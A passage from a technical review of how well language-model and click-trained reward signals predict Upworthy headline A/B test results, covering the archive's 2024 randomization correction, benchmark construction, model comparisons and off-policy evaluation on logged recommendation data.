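A session counted as an impression even if the reader never scrolled to the package, which was sometimes at the bottom of the page. Matias and colleagues therefore describe the experiments as intent-to-treat studies, which measure the effect of offering a version whether or not people see it. If half the visitors never reached the package, the click rates and the differences between them would be half as large as among people who saw it.

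Editors watched the counts on a dashboard and stopped a test when they were satisfied. This tends to exaggerate differences, because an editor is more likely to stop while one version is ahead by chance. The archive has only the final counts, so analysts can't fully correct for this bias. The archive's "significance" column is a score that compared a package with earlier packages on the same pages, not a measure of statistical significance. Upworthy kept changing the formula for this score.

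The archive has no data on individual readers, so researchers can't use it to find out whether a headline worked better for older readers, how long people stayed on the article after clicking, or whether they came back. It includes daily site-wide figures for visitors and session length, but researchers can't link these to particular headlines. The image files are also missing.

Matias and colleagues randomly divided the experiments into an exploratory part (4,873 tests), a confirmatory part (22,743) and a holdout (4,871) to discourage researchers from testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. At first, researchers could freely use only the exploratory part, and got the confirmatory part after peer reviewers approved their analysis plan. All three parts are now public, according to the Upworthy Research Archive's home page. The division balanced the parts by week, so each covers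 the whole period, and training a model on one part and testing it on another would not show how well it predicts later experiments.

### The 2024 correction

About two years after publication, a researcher who had worked with the archive told its creators that some tests had a sample ratio mismatch. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019) uses this term for an experiment in which the observed split of participants differs from the intended one. Small differences are normal. In test 2 above, a fair coin would give each headline about 4,118 of the 8,235 sessions, with a standard deviation of √8,235 / 2 ≈ 45. The actual counts are less than one standard deviation from that. A split of 4,300 to 3,935 would be four standard deviations away and strong evidence of a fault. Such faults are fairly common. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a web page on the problem,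 quotes company researchers who found a mismatch in about 6% of experiments at Microsoft.

Matias describes the investigation in a post from June 2024. Before publishing the archive, its creators had checked Upworthy's randomization code and interviewed its engineers. When they plotted the suspicious tests by date, they found that the problem lasted from June 2013 to January 2014. The engineers could not remember any change that would explain this, but they suggested that the cause might be the cache, an outside service that stored copies of pages to handle surges of visitors.

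On this theory, Upworthy's software still chose versions at random, but the cache stored a page with one version and served it to everyone until the copy expired. The cache then fetched a new copy, perhaps with a different version. This would have randomized versions by block of time instead of by session. As supporting evidence, the creators found that the imbalance varied with the hour when Upworthy had published the experiment. They no longer had the cache's settings, so the theory remains their best guess.

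Assigning headlines by blocks of time can produce a false winner. Suppose two equally good headlines alternate by the hour, and a widely shared article brings unusually keen readers to the site during one hour. The headline shown then will get more clicks because those readers click more. The usual standard error will also be much too small, because it is calculated as if thousands of sessions had been assigned independently, when only a few blocks were.

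*Author Correction* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive. It advises researchers to treat all tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014 as not randomized and to leave them out of causal analyses. A new column marks these tests. Keeping those with balanced counts would be unsafe, because blocks of time can produce equal counts by chance.

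The archive's creators also asked seven teams that had published causal findings from it to repeat their analyses without the flagged tests. According to Matias, no finding changed materially. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and found, among other things, that longer headlines and negative emotion words raised click rates. Its new results were almost identical to the old ones. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) had estimated that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and that result also held.

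These re-analyses are more reassuring about averages over thousands of tests, which a faulty minority can barely change, than about a benchmark for reward signals, where each test supplies a right answer. A faulty test can supply a wrong answer, and a model trained on the flagged tests would learn from the wrong answers as well.

### Turning the archive into a benchmark

The first step is to drop the flagged period. Jung and An, Persson and colleagues, and *TEA-Time* (2026), a study of how treatment effects change over time, all do this.

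The next step is to find packages that differ only in the headline. If two packages in a test had different images, nobody can tell whether the headline or the image caused the difference in clicks. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias split each test into sets of packages with the same image and discarded any set with only one headline. They began with 17,867 confirmatory tests and ended with 8,977 usable sets, although some of the loss came from headlines that their measure of concreteness could not score.

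Jung and An also require the same lead paragraph. But according to the data paper, readers saw this paragraph only after clicking, whereas the excerpt was part of the package. A strict filter should therefore require the same excerpt too.

The benchmark should compare headlines only within a test. In the table above, the losing headline in test 2 had a higher click rate than two of the three headlines in test 1. This is weak evidence about the wording, because the stories and readers were different. Upworthy's staff believed the audience could change from one day to the next. If an article about a celebrity spread widely on social media, the celebrity's fans could make up most of the participants in any test running at the time.

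Click rates also changed over time. Robertson and colleagues found that they fell as the site aged, and *TEA-Time* reports that the click rate of a group of similar headlines typically moved by 0.22 percentage points from one month to the next, about 15% of the group's average. A model trained on raw click rates would have to fit all this variation before it learned anything about wording. Subtracting the test's average click rate from each headline's click rate removes most of this variation, as does the method described earlier of giving each article its own appeal term.

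All headlines from a test should go into the same split, or a model could be evaluated on an article whose winning headline it learned in training. Splitting by test ID can still put the same headline in both sets, because editors who were unhappy with a result could change some packages and start another test, which the archive records as a new experiment. Ye and colleagues set aside 20% of their 17,681 headline tests for evaluation, then removed those that repeated a headline from the training set. This left 3,263 tests, about 270 fewer than the original 20%.

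Ye and colleagues made their main split at random. A split by date is closer to how a publisher would use the signal, to choose headlines for future stories. Jung and An split the tests at 1 October 2014 and used the last three months of the training period to tune their models. Their evaluation set has 4,407 groups of comparable headlines.

A split by date is a harder test if the relation between wording and clicks changes over time, but a change in the overall click rate need not matter. Persson and colleagues fitted their calibration on the earliest 80% of the question-headline tests and applied it to the rest, and the error in the estimated effect was at most 0.013 percentage points. They explain that much of the difference between the two periods was a shift in click rates that affected both versions equally and so cancelled out.

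### How much one test can show

Tests that pass all these checks are still noisy. The median version in Persson and colleagues' subset has 3,178 impressions, so at a click rate of 1%, which is typical for the archive, it gets about 32 clicks. The standard error worked out earlier for the difference between two such versions is 0.25 percentage points, or about 8 clicks. A difference must be at least 1.96 times the standard error, or 0.49 points, to be significant at the 5% level. That is roughly 24 clicks for one headline and 40 for the other. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true difference must be about 0.70 points, which at this click rate means one headline has about twice the click rate of the other, for example 1.35% against 0.65%.

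Researchers have found much smaller effects for particular features of headlines. By Robertson and colleagues' estimate, an extra negative word raises a click rate of 1% by about 0.023 percentage points. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias estimate that, in the tests with the vaguest headlines, a more concrete headline would get a click rate of 0.91% and a less concrete one 0.86%. Headlines phrased as questions get click rates that are 0.116 percentage points lower on average. The table shows how well a test with two versions would detect effects of these sizes if both versions had click rates near 1%.

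| True difference | Chance that the better version gets more clicks (3,178 impressions each) | Impressions per version for an 80% chance of significance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.023 points (one negative word) | 54% | 2.9 million |
| 0.05 points (concreteness) | 58% | 620,000 |
| 0.116 points (question) | 68% | 115,000 |
| 0.5 points | 98% | 6,200 |

Averaging across many tests in the archive can still establish small effects. The average penalty on questions across 417 tests has a standard error of 0.024 points, about a tenth of the standard error for a typical single test. Whole headlines can also differ by much more than one feature would suggest. In test 2 above, the gap is 1.88 points, about six times its standard error.

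### Keeping only significant pairs

Because so many comparisons are inconclusive, some benchmarks include only pairs with a statistically significant difference. Jung and An keep the pair with the smallest p-value in a test. In test 1 above, this rule would select the Yoko Ono headline and the one about the water supply (p = 0.008). It would leave out the Yoko Ono headline and the runner-up (p = 0.052), although an editor would most need help choosing between those two.

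The filter makes the labels more reliable. In the earlier example, where true differences varied as much as the sampling error, a perfect signal had 75% pair accuracy. A filter at the 5% level keeps about 17% of the pairs, and the winner is the better headline in 96% of them, which raises the perfect signal's accuracy to 96%. Any signal can score much higher on a filtered benchmark, but that accuracy does not apply to the pairs that the filter removed.

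The filter also exaggerates the effects, because a pair is more likely to pass if chance has widened the gap. In the same example, the observed gaps in the surviving pairs are on average twice the true ones. A signal that predicted every true effect exactly would have a calibration slope of 1.56 on these pairs, so an evaluator would wrongly conclude that its predictions were too small. Filtered pairs are therefore suitable for testing whether a signal picks the right headline, but not how accurately it predicts the size of the difference.

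Picking the most significant of several pairs makes this worse. If four headlines had identical click rates, chance would produce at least one significant pair in about 20% of tests. Jung and An found a significant pair in 67% of their evaluation tests, so most of their pairs probably reflect a real difference. But choosing the most extreme comparison in each test widens the measured gaps, and the editors' habit of stopping tests when they liked the result could have widened some of them further.

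Evaluators can avoid these distortions by choosing pairs without looking at the clicks. Persson and colleagues took the two versions with the most impressions in each test, giving 3,603 pairs. Selection does not inflate the observed differences in such pairs, but evaluators still have to allow for noise when interpreting the accuracy. Using every pair also adds information. When Jung and An compared two of their trained models on all 38,931 pairs within their evaluation tests, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy was about 0.4 points, down from 1.1 points on the 2,892 significant pairs.

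## How well do reward signals predict the results of headline tests?

When two headlines in the Upworthy archive have a clear winner, models trained on clicks from earlier tests pick it about 83% to 88% of the time. Prompted language models reach 74% at best. Other measures on the same archive give much weaker results.

### Early results from LOLA

In the July 2024 draft of *LOLA*, Ye and colleagues started with 140,655 pairs of headlines from 17,681 tests. They used only the 39,158 pairs (28%) whose click rates differed at the 5% significance level.

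GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked which headline was catchier in 1,000 of the pairs. GPT-3.5 picked the headline that had won the test 54.2% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 57.3% of the time. When the prompt also contained two or five example pairs with the winner marked, GPT-4's accuracy rose to between 60.8% and 63.6%. Examples with the wrong headline marked as the winner helped about as much, so the examples seem to have clarified the task without teaching GPT-4 what readers preferred.

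People found the task just as hard. In a survey, respondents asked to pick the catchier headline in such pairs were not significantly more accurate than random guessing. A reward model trained on such answers would probably have learned little about which headlines get more clicks.

Models trained on clicks did much better. Ye and colleagues converted the headlines to embeddings with an OpenAI model and fitted a logistic regression to the pairs from 80% of the tests. It got 82.5% of the remaining pairs right. A fine-tuned Llama-3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, did only slightly better, at 83.4%. The choice of embeddings mattered more. The same regression scored about 68% with Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers.

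The November 2024 version of the paper reported top-1 hit rate instead of pair accuracy, and the results looked far worse. GPT-4 picked the best headline in 38% to 40% of tests, the embedding model in 46.3% and the fine-tuned Llama-3 in 46.9%. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Ye and colleagues describe the trained models as only marginally more accurate than random predictions. The new measure was harder because it included tests with no clear winner and required the model to pick the best of several headlines rather than the better of two.

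"Marginally" may also be too harsh. The paper gives 33.0% as the accuracy of random guessing, but the numbers of headlines in its 17,681 tests imply about 25%, close to the 25.1% in Jung and An's test set. The trained models' hit rate was nearly double that 25%.

An imperfect prediction can still be useful at the start of an experiment. The LOLA algorithm treats a predicted click rate as if it came from extra impressions, so a prediction of 1% might count as 1,000 impressions with 10 clicks. It then sends more readers to the headlines that are doing well. In simulations based on the archive, LOLA got 8% to 9% more clicks than a standard A/B test when traffic was scarce. With more traffic, it got 4% to 5% more than either the A/B test or the model's predictions alone.

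### Asking a model and training it on clicks

Jung and An made a more direct comparison by using the same model for both methods: Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They either asked it which of two headlines it would click or fine-tuned it on the results of earlier tests. They evaluated both methods on the 2,892 significant pairs from their later tests.

The researchers registered their main comparison, between two training methods, in advance and logged every later change to the plan. The first method, described earlier, fits click counts with a separate term for the article's appeal. The second shows the model the headlines from a test together and fits each one's share of the click rates. The first got 87.4% of pairs right and the second 86.5%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 2.0 points, so the first method did not meet the registered criterion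 for beating the second.

Jung and An added some of the comparisons with prompted models later, including the run of Claude Opus 5.5 on all 2,892 pairs. However, the gap between prompted and trained models is far larger than sampling error could explain.

| Signal | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline got the higher click rate | 72.1% |
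| Classifier on sentence embeddings | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained to predict click rates | 82.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained on click counts | 83.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained to pick the winner of a pair | 85.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on shares of click rates | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on click counts | 87.4% |

In one pair, the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click rate of 1.20%. The alternative, which said that Batman had PTSD and ended with "What gives?", had a click rate of 0.27%. The untrained 8B model and Opus picked the Batman headline, while the 8B model trained on click-rate shares picked the winner.

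More elaborate prompting did not close the gap. On a subset of 600 pairs, Opus with high reasoning effort and a majority vote over five answers got 73.7% right, about the same as the embedding classifier. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 62.8% of all pairs right when simply asked, and 71.2% with the ten most similar solved pairs in its prompt. Sonnet gained more from examples than GPT-4 had, but remained 15 points behind the 8B model trained on click-rate shares.

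The advantage of training came partly from the 8B model's existing representation of language. A simple classifier fitted to the untrained model's internal features got 81.3% of pairs right, which closes more than half of the gap between the embedding classifier and the model trained on click-rate shares. Fine-tuning added the rest, but it needed enough data. The model trained on shares got 77.8% right with a quarter of the training tests and 84.5% with half of them. The embedding classifier improved only from 73.6% with a quarter of its training pairs to 74.7% with all of them.

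Fine-tuning does not always beat embeddings, however. *Comparative Analysis of Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (Sirsat, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports a top-1 hit rate of 42.79% for a regression on embeddings and 35.70% for a fine-tuned Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. In Jung and An's experiments, a model of the same size beat the embedding classifier by more than 8 points of pair accuracy. The two studies used different measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that how a small model is trained matters as much as its size. Sirsat and colleagues also conclude that embedding models are better calibrated, but a top-1 hit rate cannot show this because it ignores the size of the predictions.

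The trained models could handle some kinds of headlines they had never seen. Jung and An removed every pair with a question mark from the training data and tested the models on pairs with one. The embedding classifier's accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which was within the margin of error, and the 8B click-rate model's accuracy did not change. Training the classifier only on tests from before late June 2013 and predicting those from 2015 lowered its accuracy by 3.3 points. Training it on an equally small sample of recent pairs lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points, so having less data explains much of the loss.

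Because the archive is public, a language model could have memorised headlines from it. When Jung and An gave the untrained 8B model the first half of each of 600 headlines, it completed only one exactly. They did not run this check on the Claude models, whose prompt named Upworthy and the years of the tests. Remembering the winners could only have helped the Claude models, so it cannot explain why they did worse than the trained models.

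### What prompted models misjudge

The untrained 8B model preferred question headlines with both prompt wordings. Its picks had a correlation with question marks of +0.075 when asked which headline it would click and +0.101 when asked which had the higher click rate. The correlation for readers' clicks was −0.174. Random mistakes would pull a correlation towards zero but would not reverse it, so this preference is a systematic error.

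The evidence against Opus is less clear. Its picks had a correlation of −0.072 with question marks, less than half as strong as the readers' −0.174. If Opus's mistakes had nothing to do with question marks, an accuracy of 72.1% would shrink the readers' correlation to (2 × 0.721 − 1) × −0.174 = −0.077, almost exactly what Jung and An found for Opus. Their main test instead compared Opus with the embedding classifier after adding enough random errors to lower the classifier's accuracy to Opus's level. By that standard, Opus underestimated the penalty on questions. The result therefore depends on which mistakes one expects from an unbiased judge.

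Sonnet had a more noticeable preference for long headlines. In the 2,292 pairs outside the 600-pair subset, headline length correlated at +0.112 with winning but at +0.222 with Sonnet's picks when the prompt asked about click rates.

The wording of the question also affected accuracy. On the same pairs, Sonnet was right 68.0% of the time when asked which headline got the higher click rate and 65.5% when asked which one it would click. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was right 61.4% and 51.1% of the time, respectively. A developer who wants to predict an audience's behaviour should therefore ask the model for a prediction rather than ask it to act as a reader.

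### News clicks, watch time and likes

Training had a less consistent advantage outside headline tests. Jung and An used three other datasets. The task in MIND, a log from Microsoft News, was to identify which article a reader had clicked in a list of up to five. The task in KuaiRand, from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, was to identify which of two videos a person had watched for longer. The task in MicroLens, from another video platform, was to identify whether a video was in the top or bottom quarter for likes per view. The table compares Sonnet with an 8B model trained on each dataset.

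| Outcome and information given | Random guessing | Sonnet 5.5, asked | Qwen3 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| News clicks, headlines only | 22% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| News clicks, with the reader's past clicks | 22% | 38.1% | 40.2% |
| Watch time, captions only | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Watch time, with the viewer's history | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| Likes per view, title and category | 50% | 60.6% | 71.8% |
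| Likes per view, with descriptions of four frames | 50% | 61.7% | 79.1% |

For news clicks, knowing the reader's history helped much more than training did. The trained model's small lead over Sonnet disappeared on 3,000 new lists, where the model scored 38.1% and Sonnet scored 38.6%. For watch time, no method that used only captions did much better than guessing. The viewer's history helped Sonnet but not the trained model, which may not have learned to use it.

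Training helped most clearly in predicting likes per view. On 200 new videos with frame descriptions, the trained model got 78.0% right and Sonnet got 58.0%. A model given only each video's length scored 68.6% on the first sample, so much of the trained model's success with titles alone may have come from this incidental clue. With frame descriptions, the trained model still led on new videos matched for length.

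Only the watch-time pairs came from videos that the platform inserted into people's feeds at random. A recommender system influenced who saw the news articles and the liked videos, so success on those two datasets does not show that a model predicts a causal effect.

### Panels of simulated readers

Some developers prompt a language model to answer as many different people, hoping the average will resemble a real audience. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested a panel of ten personas based on the demographics of US social-media users in Upworthy's time. For each headline, every persona gave three scores for how likely it was to click, and a generic reader gave 30, so both methods used 30 scores.

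The comparison used 188 tests in which one headline clearly beat all the others. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the panel scored the winning headline highest in 39.1% of tests, and the generic reader did so in 54.8%. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the figures were 42.0% and 61.7%. The 95% interval for the generic reader's lead was 7 to 24 percentage points with Gemini and 11 to 29 with GPT-4.1.

About 40 of the selected tests came from the months with suspect randomization. Without them, the generic reader still led by 11.4 points with Gemini and 22.4 with GPT-4.1, but its advantage in ranking all the headlines in a test was no longer clearly different from zero with Gemini. Maiorano describes the study as exploratory because the tests were selected after the outcomes had been examined. In a looser comparison on Reddit posts, the panel did better than the generic reader.

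Jung and An tried a more elaborate panel of eight typical readers, which Sonnet described after seeing groups of past winning headlines. A formula fitted to 800 pairs with known winners combined the personas' answers. This panel got 71.0% of the 600-pair subset right, about the same as the embedding classifier. It cannot be compared directly with Maiorano's panel, because its personas were based on clicks rather than demographics.

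### The size of the penalty on questions

Persson and colleagues tested whether calibration could correct the size of a predicted effect. GPT-4o mini's raw predictions recovered only 39% of the average penalty on question headlines in their 417 tests. The prompt asked for the click rate each headline would get from a typical Upworthy reader on Facebook.

Persson and colleagues calibrated these predictions to observed click rates separately with a straight line, random forests, and gradient-boosted trees. The last two methods combine many decision trees and can fit curved relationships. They divided the tests into five parts and predicted each part with a calibration fitted to the other four. The last column of the table is the gap between the estimated and the human effect, divided by the gap's standard error. Values above about 2 are statistically significant.

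| Estimate | Effect on click rate (points) | Share of human effect | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | −0.116 | 100% | – |
| GPT-4o mini, raw | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |

Persson and colleagues say that the two flexible calibrations close the gap, by which they mean that the remaining difference is within sampling error. But the best estimate still misses about a third of the effect. The 95% interval for the random forest's gap includes zero but extends to nearly 0.1 points, so the remaining error could still be large.

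The calibrations also used headline length, which can differ between the two versions, so some of the recovered effect may come from length rather than from GPT-4o mini's answers. Memorisation is a less likely explanation, because GPT-4o mini never came close to reproducing the rest of a headline when given the first four words of 300 headlines.

The falsification test described earlier checked the level of the predictions rather than the effect of questions. With the straight line, observed click rates in the latest 20% of the question tests were on average 0.20 points (3.8 standard errors) higher than predicted, while the two flexible methods passed. Because this test pools question headlines with the others, a calibration that predicted 0.20 points too low for every headline would fail it but still get the effect of questions exactly right. The straight line failed both tests, with an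 error of 3.8 standard errors in click rates and 2.3 in the effect of questions.

### A precise score for a different quality

Schultzberg also used GPT-4o mini to rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to make them click. Each headline's score was the average of five ratings from 0 to 100. The outcome was still the click rate.

The data came from the archive's exploratory part, excluding tests from the suspect months. In each test, the headline with the most impressions served as the baseline and the one with the next most as the intervention. The sample was limited to tests that had a minimum number of impressions and whose two headlines differed in one of ten text features, which left 183 tests.

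Across these tests, differences in the rating explained almost none of the variation in the effects on clicks (squared correlation 0.023, after correction for sampling noise). Noise cannot account for such a low figure, because the reliability ratios, 0.93 for the reward effects and 0.74 for the effects on clicks, were high enough that a strong relationship would have been visible even without the correction.

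On these data, Schultzberg's rule for skipping experiments would allow a new headline to ship untested only if its rating was at least 134 points higher than the old one's. That is impossible on a 100-point scale, so the rule required a randomized test for all 183 changes, which is appropriate when the score is uninformative.

A clear headline may attract some readers and give others less reason to click, so there was no strong reason to expect the rating to track clicks. The relationship might be stronger for certain kinds of change, but with only 9 to 27 tests for each text feature, Schultzberg could not establish one for any of them.

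### Why the figures differ

GPT-4o mini had very different results in two of these studies. When prompted for click rates, it predicted the correct sign for the average effect of questions, but in Schultzberg's study its clarity scores had almost no value for predicting clicks. The difference is also partly due to how the studies measured performance. An average over 417 tests can have the right sign even if the model is often wrong about individual tests, while a correlation across tests depends on how well the model distinguishes between them.

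The choice of tests can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-4.1, without any training, picked the top headline in 61.7% of Maiorano's tests, while Jung and An's best 8B model did so in 47.0% of theirs. Maiorano kept only the 190 of 1,695 tests in which the winner beat every rival by a significant margin. Jung and An included all their test groups, even those whose headlines did about equally well.

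Pair accuracy and squared correlation can be compared if true effects, scores and sampling errors are all normally distributed with mean zero. If r is the correlation between a signal and the true effects, the signal picks the truly better headline in this share of pairs:

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Schultzberg's squared correlation of 0.023 corresponds to r = 0.15 and a share of 55%. The table shows the same conversion for Jung and An's results, again under the assumptions that true effects vary as much as the sampling error and that a filter keeps only pairs significant at the 5% level.

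| Signal | Accuracy on significant pairs | Squared correlation with true effects | Truly better headline picked, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, rating clarity | 58% (implied) | 0.023 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% | about 0.19 (implied) | 64% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on shares of click rates | 86.5% | about 0.55 (implied) | 77% |

The clarity rating would do worse than Opus on any of these measures, but the gap between 0.023 and 72.1% is much smaller than it looks. The implied figures for Opus and the trained model are probably somewhat too high, because Jung and An kept the most clearly separated pair in each test, which makes the task easier than the filter assumed here does. An editor choosing between two ordinary headlines can therefore expect the trained model to pick the better one about three times in four, and to make most of its mistakes on pairs where the choice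 makes little difference.

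## What can recommendation and advertising logs with known assignment probabilities test?

In an Upworthy test, every reader had the same chance of seeing each of a few headlines. A recommendation or advertising system chooses separately for each user, often among many more options, and favours those it predicts will do well, so its log is confounded. If the system chooses partly at random and records the probability of each choice, analysts can correct for the confounding and estimate how many clicks a different selection policy would have received. This method, called off-policy evaluation, tests how well a reward signal can be used to choose options, which is what developers usually want it for.

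### Weighting a logged record

A record in such a log has four parts:

- the situation x, meaning what the system knew about the user and the moment
- the option a that the system showed
- the assignment probability p(a|x), the chance the system had of showing that option in that situation
- the outcome r, such as a click

The log can contain outcomes only for the options the system showed. Researchers call this bandit data, because a gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") also learns only what the chosen machine pays.

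A policy is a rule for choosing. It gives each option a probability π(a|x) in each situation. "Show whatever the reward model scores highest" is a policy that gives one option a probability of 1 and the others 0. The value of a policy is the mean outcome if it made every choice. Inverse propensity weighting estimates this value from the log of another policy:

w = π(a|x) / p(a|x)

estimated value = mean of w × r over all records

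To see why this works, take one situation and let q(x, a) be the mean outcome of option a in it. The logging system shows option a with probability p(a|x), so the expected weighted outcome is

sum over options of p(a|x) × [π(a|x) / p(a|x)] × q(x, a) = sum over options of π(a|x) × q(x, a)

The logging probability cancels, which leaves the mean outcome under the new policy. The calculation needs no model of the users, but the logging probabilities must be correct, and the logging system must have given a nonzero probability to every option that the new policy might choose.

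A hypothetical shop recommends one of three products, A, B or C, and wants to know how many clicks it would get by always showing the reward model's top choice. It has a log of five visits.

| Visit | Shown | Assignment probability | Click | Model's choice | Weight | Weight × click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.80 | 1 | A | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | A | 0.80 | 0 | A | 1.25 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0.50 | 0 | B | 2 | 0 |
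| 4 | A | 0.50 | 1 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | C | 0.05 | 1 | C | 20 | 20 |

The estimate is 21.25 / 5 = 4.25 clicks per visit, which is impossible because a visit has at most one click. If the fifth visitor had not clicked, the estimate would be 0.25. The method is still right on average, because in situations like the fifth, the shop shows C only once in 20 visits and the other 19 visits get a weight of zero. Five records are too few for the large weight and the zeros to average out.

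A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights and not by the number of records:

self-normalized estimate = sum of w × r / sum of w

This gives 21.25 / 24.5 = 0.87. The result can never exceed the largest observed outcome, at the price of a small bias that fades as the log grows. But the fifth visit still has 82% of the total weight, and without its click the estimate would drop to 0.05. The effective sample size measures how serious this is:

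effective sample size = (sum of w)² / sum of w²

The effective sample size here is 24.5² / 407.1, so the five records are equivalent to about 1.5 equally weighted ones. An evaluator should report this figure with any weighted estimate. Even a log with millions of records can have a small effective sample size if the new policy often chooses options that the old one rarely showed.

### Where the reward model enters

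The reward model can also fill in the missing outcomes if its scores are in the same unit as the outcome. The direct method averages the model's predictions for its own choices. If the model in the example predicts click rates of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 for its choices in the five visits, the direct estimate is 0.44. This estimate has little noise, but the model is more likely to choose options it overrates, and those predictions raise the estimate.

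The doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and uses the log to correct them:

estimated value = mean of [q̂(x, π) + w × (r − q̂(x, a))]

Here q̂(x, a) is the model's prediction for the option shown, and q̂(x, π) is its prediction for the new policy's choice, averaged over options if the policy is random. With enough records, the estimate is right if either the assignment probabilities or the predictions are right. In the example, the first visit contributes 0.5 + 1.25 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.125 and the fifth contributes 0.6 + 20 × (1 − 0.6) = 8.6. The average over all five is 1.95, which is closer to the possible range but still outside it. Good predictions remove the noise from the random choice of which option to show, but not the noise in whether a particular person clicks. The click on the fifth visit has a weight of 20, so it still moves the five-visit average by 4.

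*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) compared several estimators, including one that shrinks large weights by replacing w with λw / (w² + λ). With λ = 100, the weight of 20 becomes 4, the weight of 1.25 hardly changes, and the estimate for the shop becomes 0.67. With a smaller λ, the estimate relies more on the reward model, and λ = 0 gives the direct method. The evaluator has to decide how much bias from the model to accept in exchange for less noise.

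An LLM judge can be tested in the first role even if its scores have no unit, because the policy only uses them to rank the options. Testing it in the second role requires first converting its scores to click rates.

### The replay method at Yahoo

The calculation is simplest when the logging system chooses uniformly at random. With K options, records in which the new policy agrees with the log have a weight of K and all others have a weight of 0, so the self-normalized estimate is the mean outcome of the matching records. Li, Chu and colleagues studied this method, which they call replay, on Yahoo's front page in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010). *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) had already used it for the same application.

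Replay goes through the log in order, keeping each event where the new policy picks the article the user saw and discarding the rest. This also works for a policy that learns as it goes, if the policy learns only from the kept events. Li and colleagues proved that, if visits are independent, a history built this way has the same distribution as one from running the policy live. Replay can discard most of a log, however. Theirs had about 40 million events from ten days in November 2009, with about 20 articles available at any moment, so replay would keep roughly 2 million.

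Yahoo could compare the replayed results with live ones, which outside researchers rarely can. During the same ten days, another group of users saw whichever article had the highest estimated click rate. Once Li and colleagues counted repeated views of an article by the same user as one view, replaying that policy on the random log gave click rates close to the live ones, both for individual articles and for each day. They needed this correction because live users kept seeing the winning article and probably became less likely to click it, whereas users in the random group rarely saw the same article for long.

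Li and colleagues then compared three policies that learned from clicks. One used a reward model that predicted an article's click rate from the user's age, gender and other features. Yahoo's editors sometimes forced an article onto the page without logging it, so the researchers checked whether the ratio of replayed to live click rates was the same for different policies on the same day. The ratios for the two simpler policies rose together with a slope of 1.02. For the simplest policy and the one with the reward model, the slope was 1.11. A reward model's replayed advantage of a few percent might therefore disappear in a live test, while a large one would probably remain.

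### Five public logs

The Open Bandit Dataset comes from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest fashion shopping site. For seven days in November 2019, the site randomly assigned each impression to either a policy that chose items uniformly at random or Thompson sampling, an algorithm that favors items more likely to be the best, given the clicks so far. For the full range of items, the click rate was 0.35% under the uniform policy and 0.50% under Thompson sampling. Because both policies ran side by side, researchers can estimate one policy's click rate from the other's log and compare the estimate with the observed rate.

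*Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) describes a public log from the advertising company Criteo, whose system filled banner ads with products. The system scored each candidate product and drew products at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on Kuaishou, the source of the watch-time data, that sometimes replaced a recommended video with one drawn uniformly at random from a pool of 7,583. The language-learning company Duolingo has published a log of practice reminders that it sent to users' phones.

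| Log | Size | What chance decided | Assignment probability | Visible content | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo front page (two releases) | 45.8 million and 27.8 million events; 271 and 652 articles | Featured article | Exact (uniform) | User features; article features in the first release only | Yahoo's Webscope catalogue |
| Open Bandit | 26.7 million impressions; 80 items | Policy and item | Exact for the uniform policy, simulated for Thompson sampling | Hashed user features; item price, brand and category | CC BY 4.0 licence |
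| Criteo banners | 103 million impressions; 1 to 6 products each | Products and their order | Exact, from the scores | 35 features, mostly category codes | Public download |
| KuaiRand | 1.19 million random insertions; 7,583 videos; 27,285 users | Whether to insert a video, and which | Uniform over videos; insertion rate withheld | User and video features, captions | Public download |
| Duolingo reminders | 200 million notifications over 35 days | Depends on the selection rule | Not in the data listing | Template used, other metadata | Public download |

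Kuaishou kept the insertion rate secret for commercial reasons. This matters little when comparing the randomly inserted videos with each other, because each had the same chance of being inserted. The app's ordinary recommendations came from 15 other policies, which did not guarantee each video an equal chance.

Duolingo's data need more care. According to Duolingo's blog post *hi its duo the ai behind the meme*, the company used to pick reminders at random from a pool and later built a bandit algorithm to choose them. An analyst has to know which rule produced a record, and which templates were available to that user, before weighting the record.

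### What the logs can support

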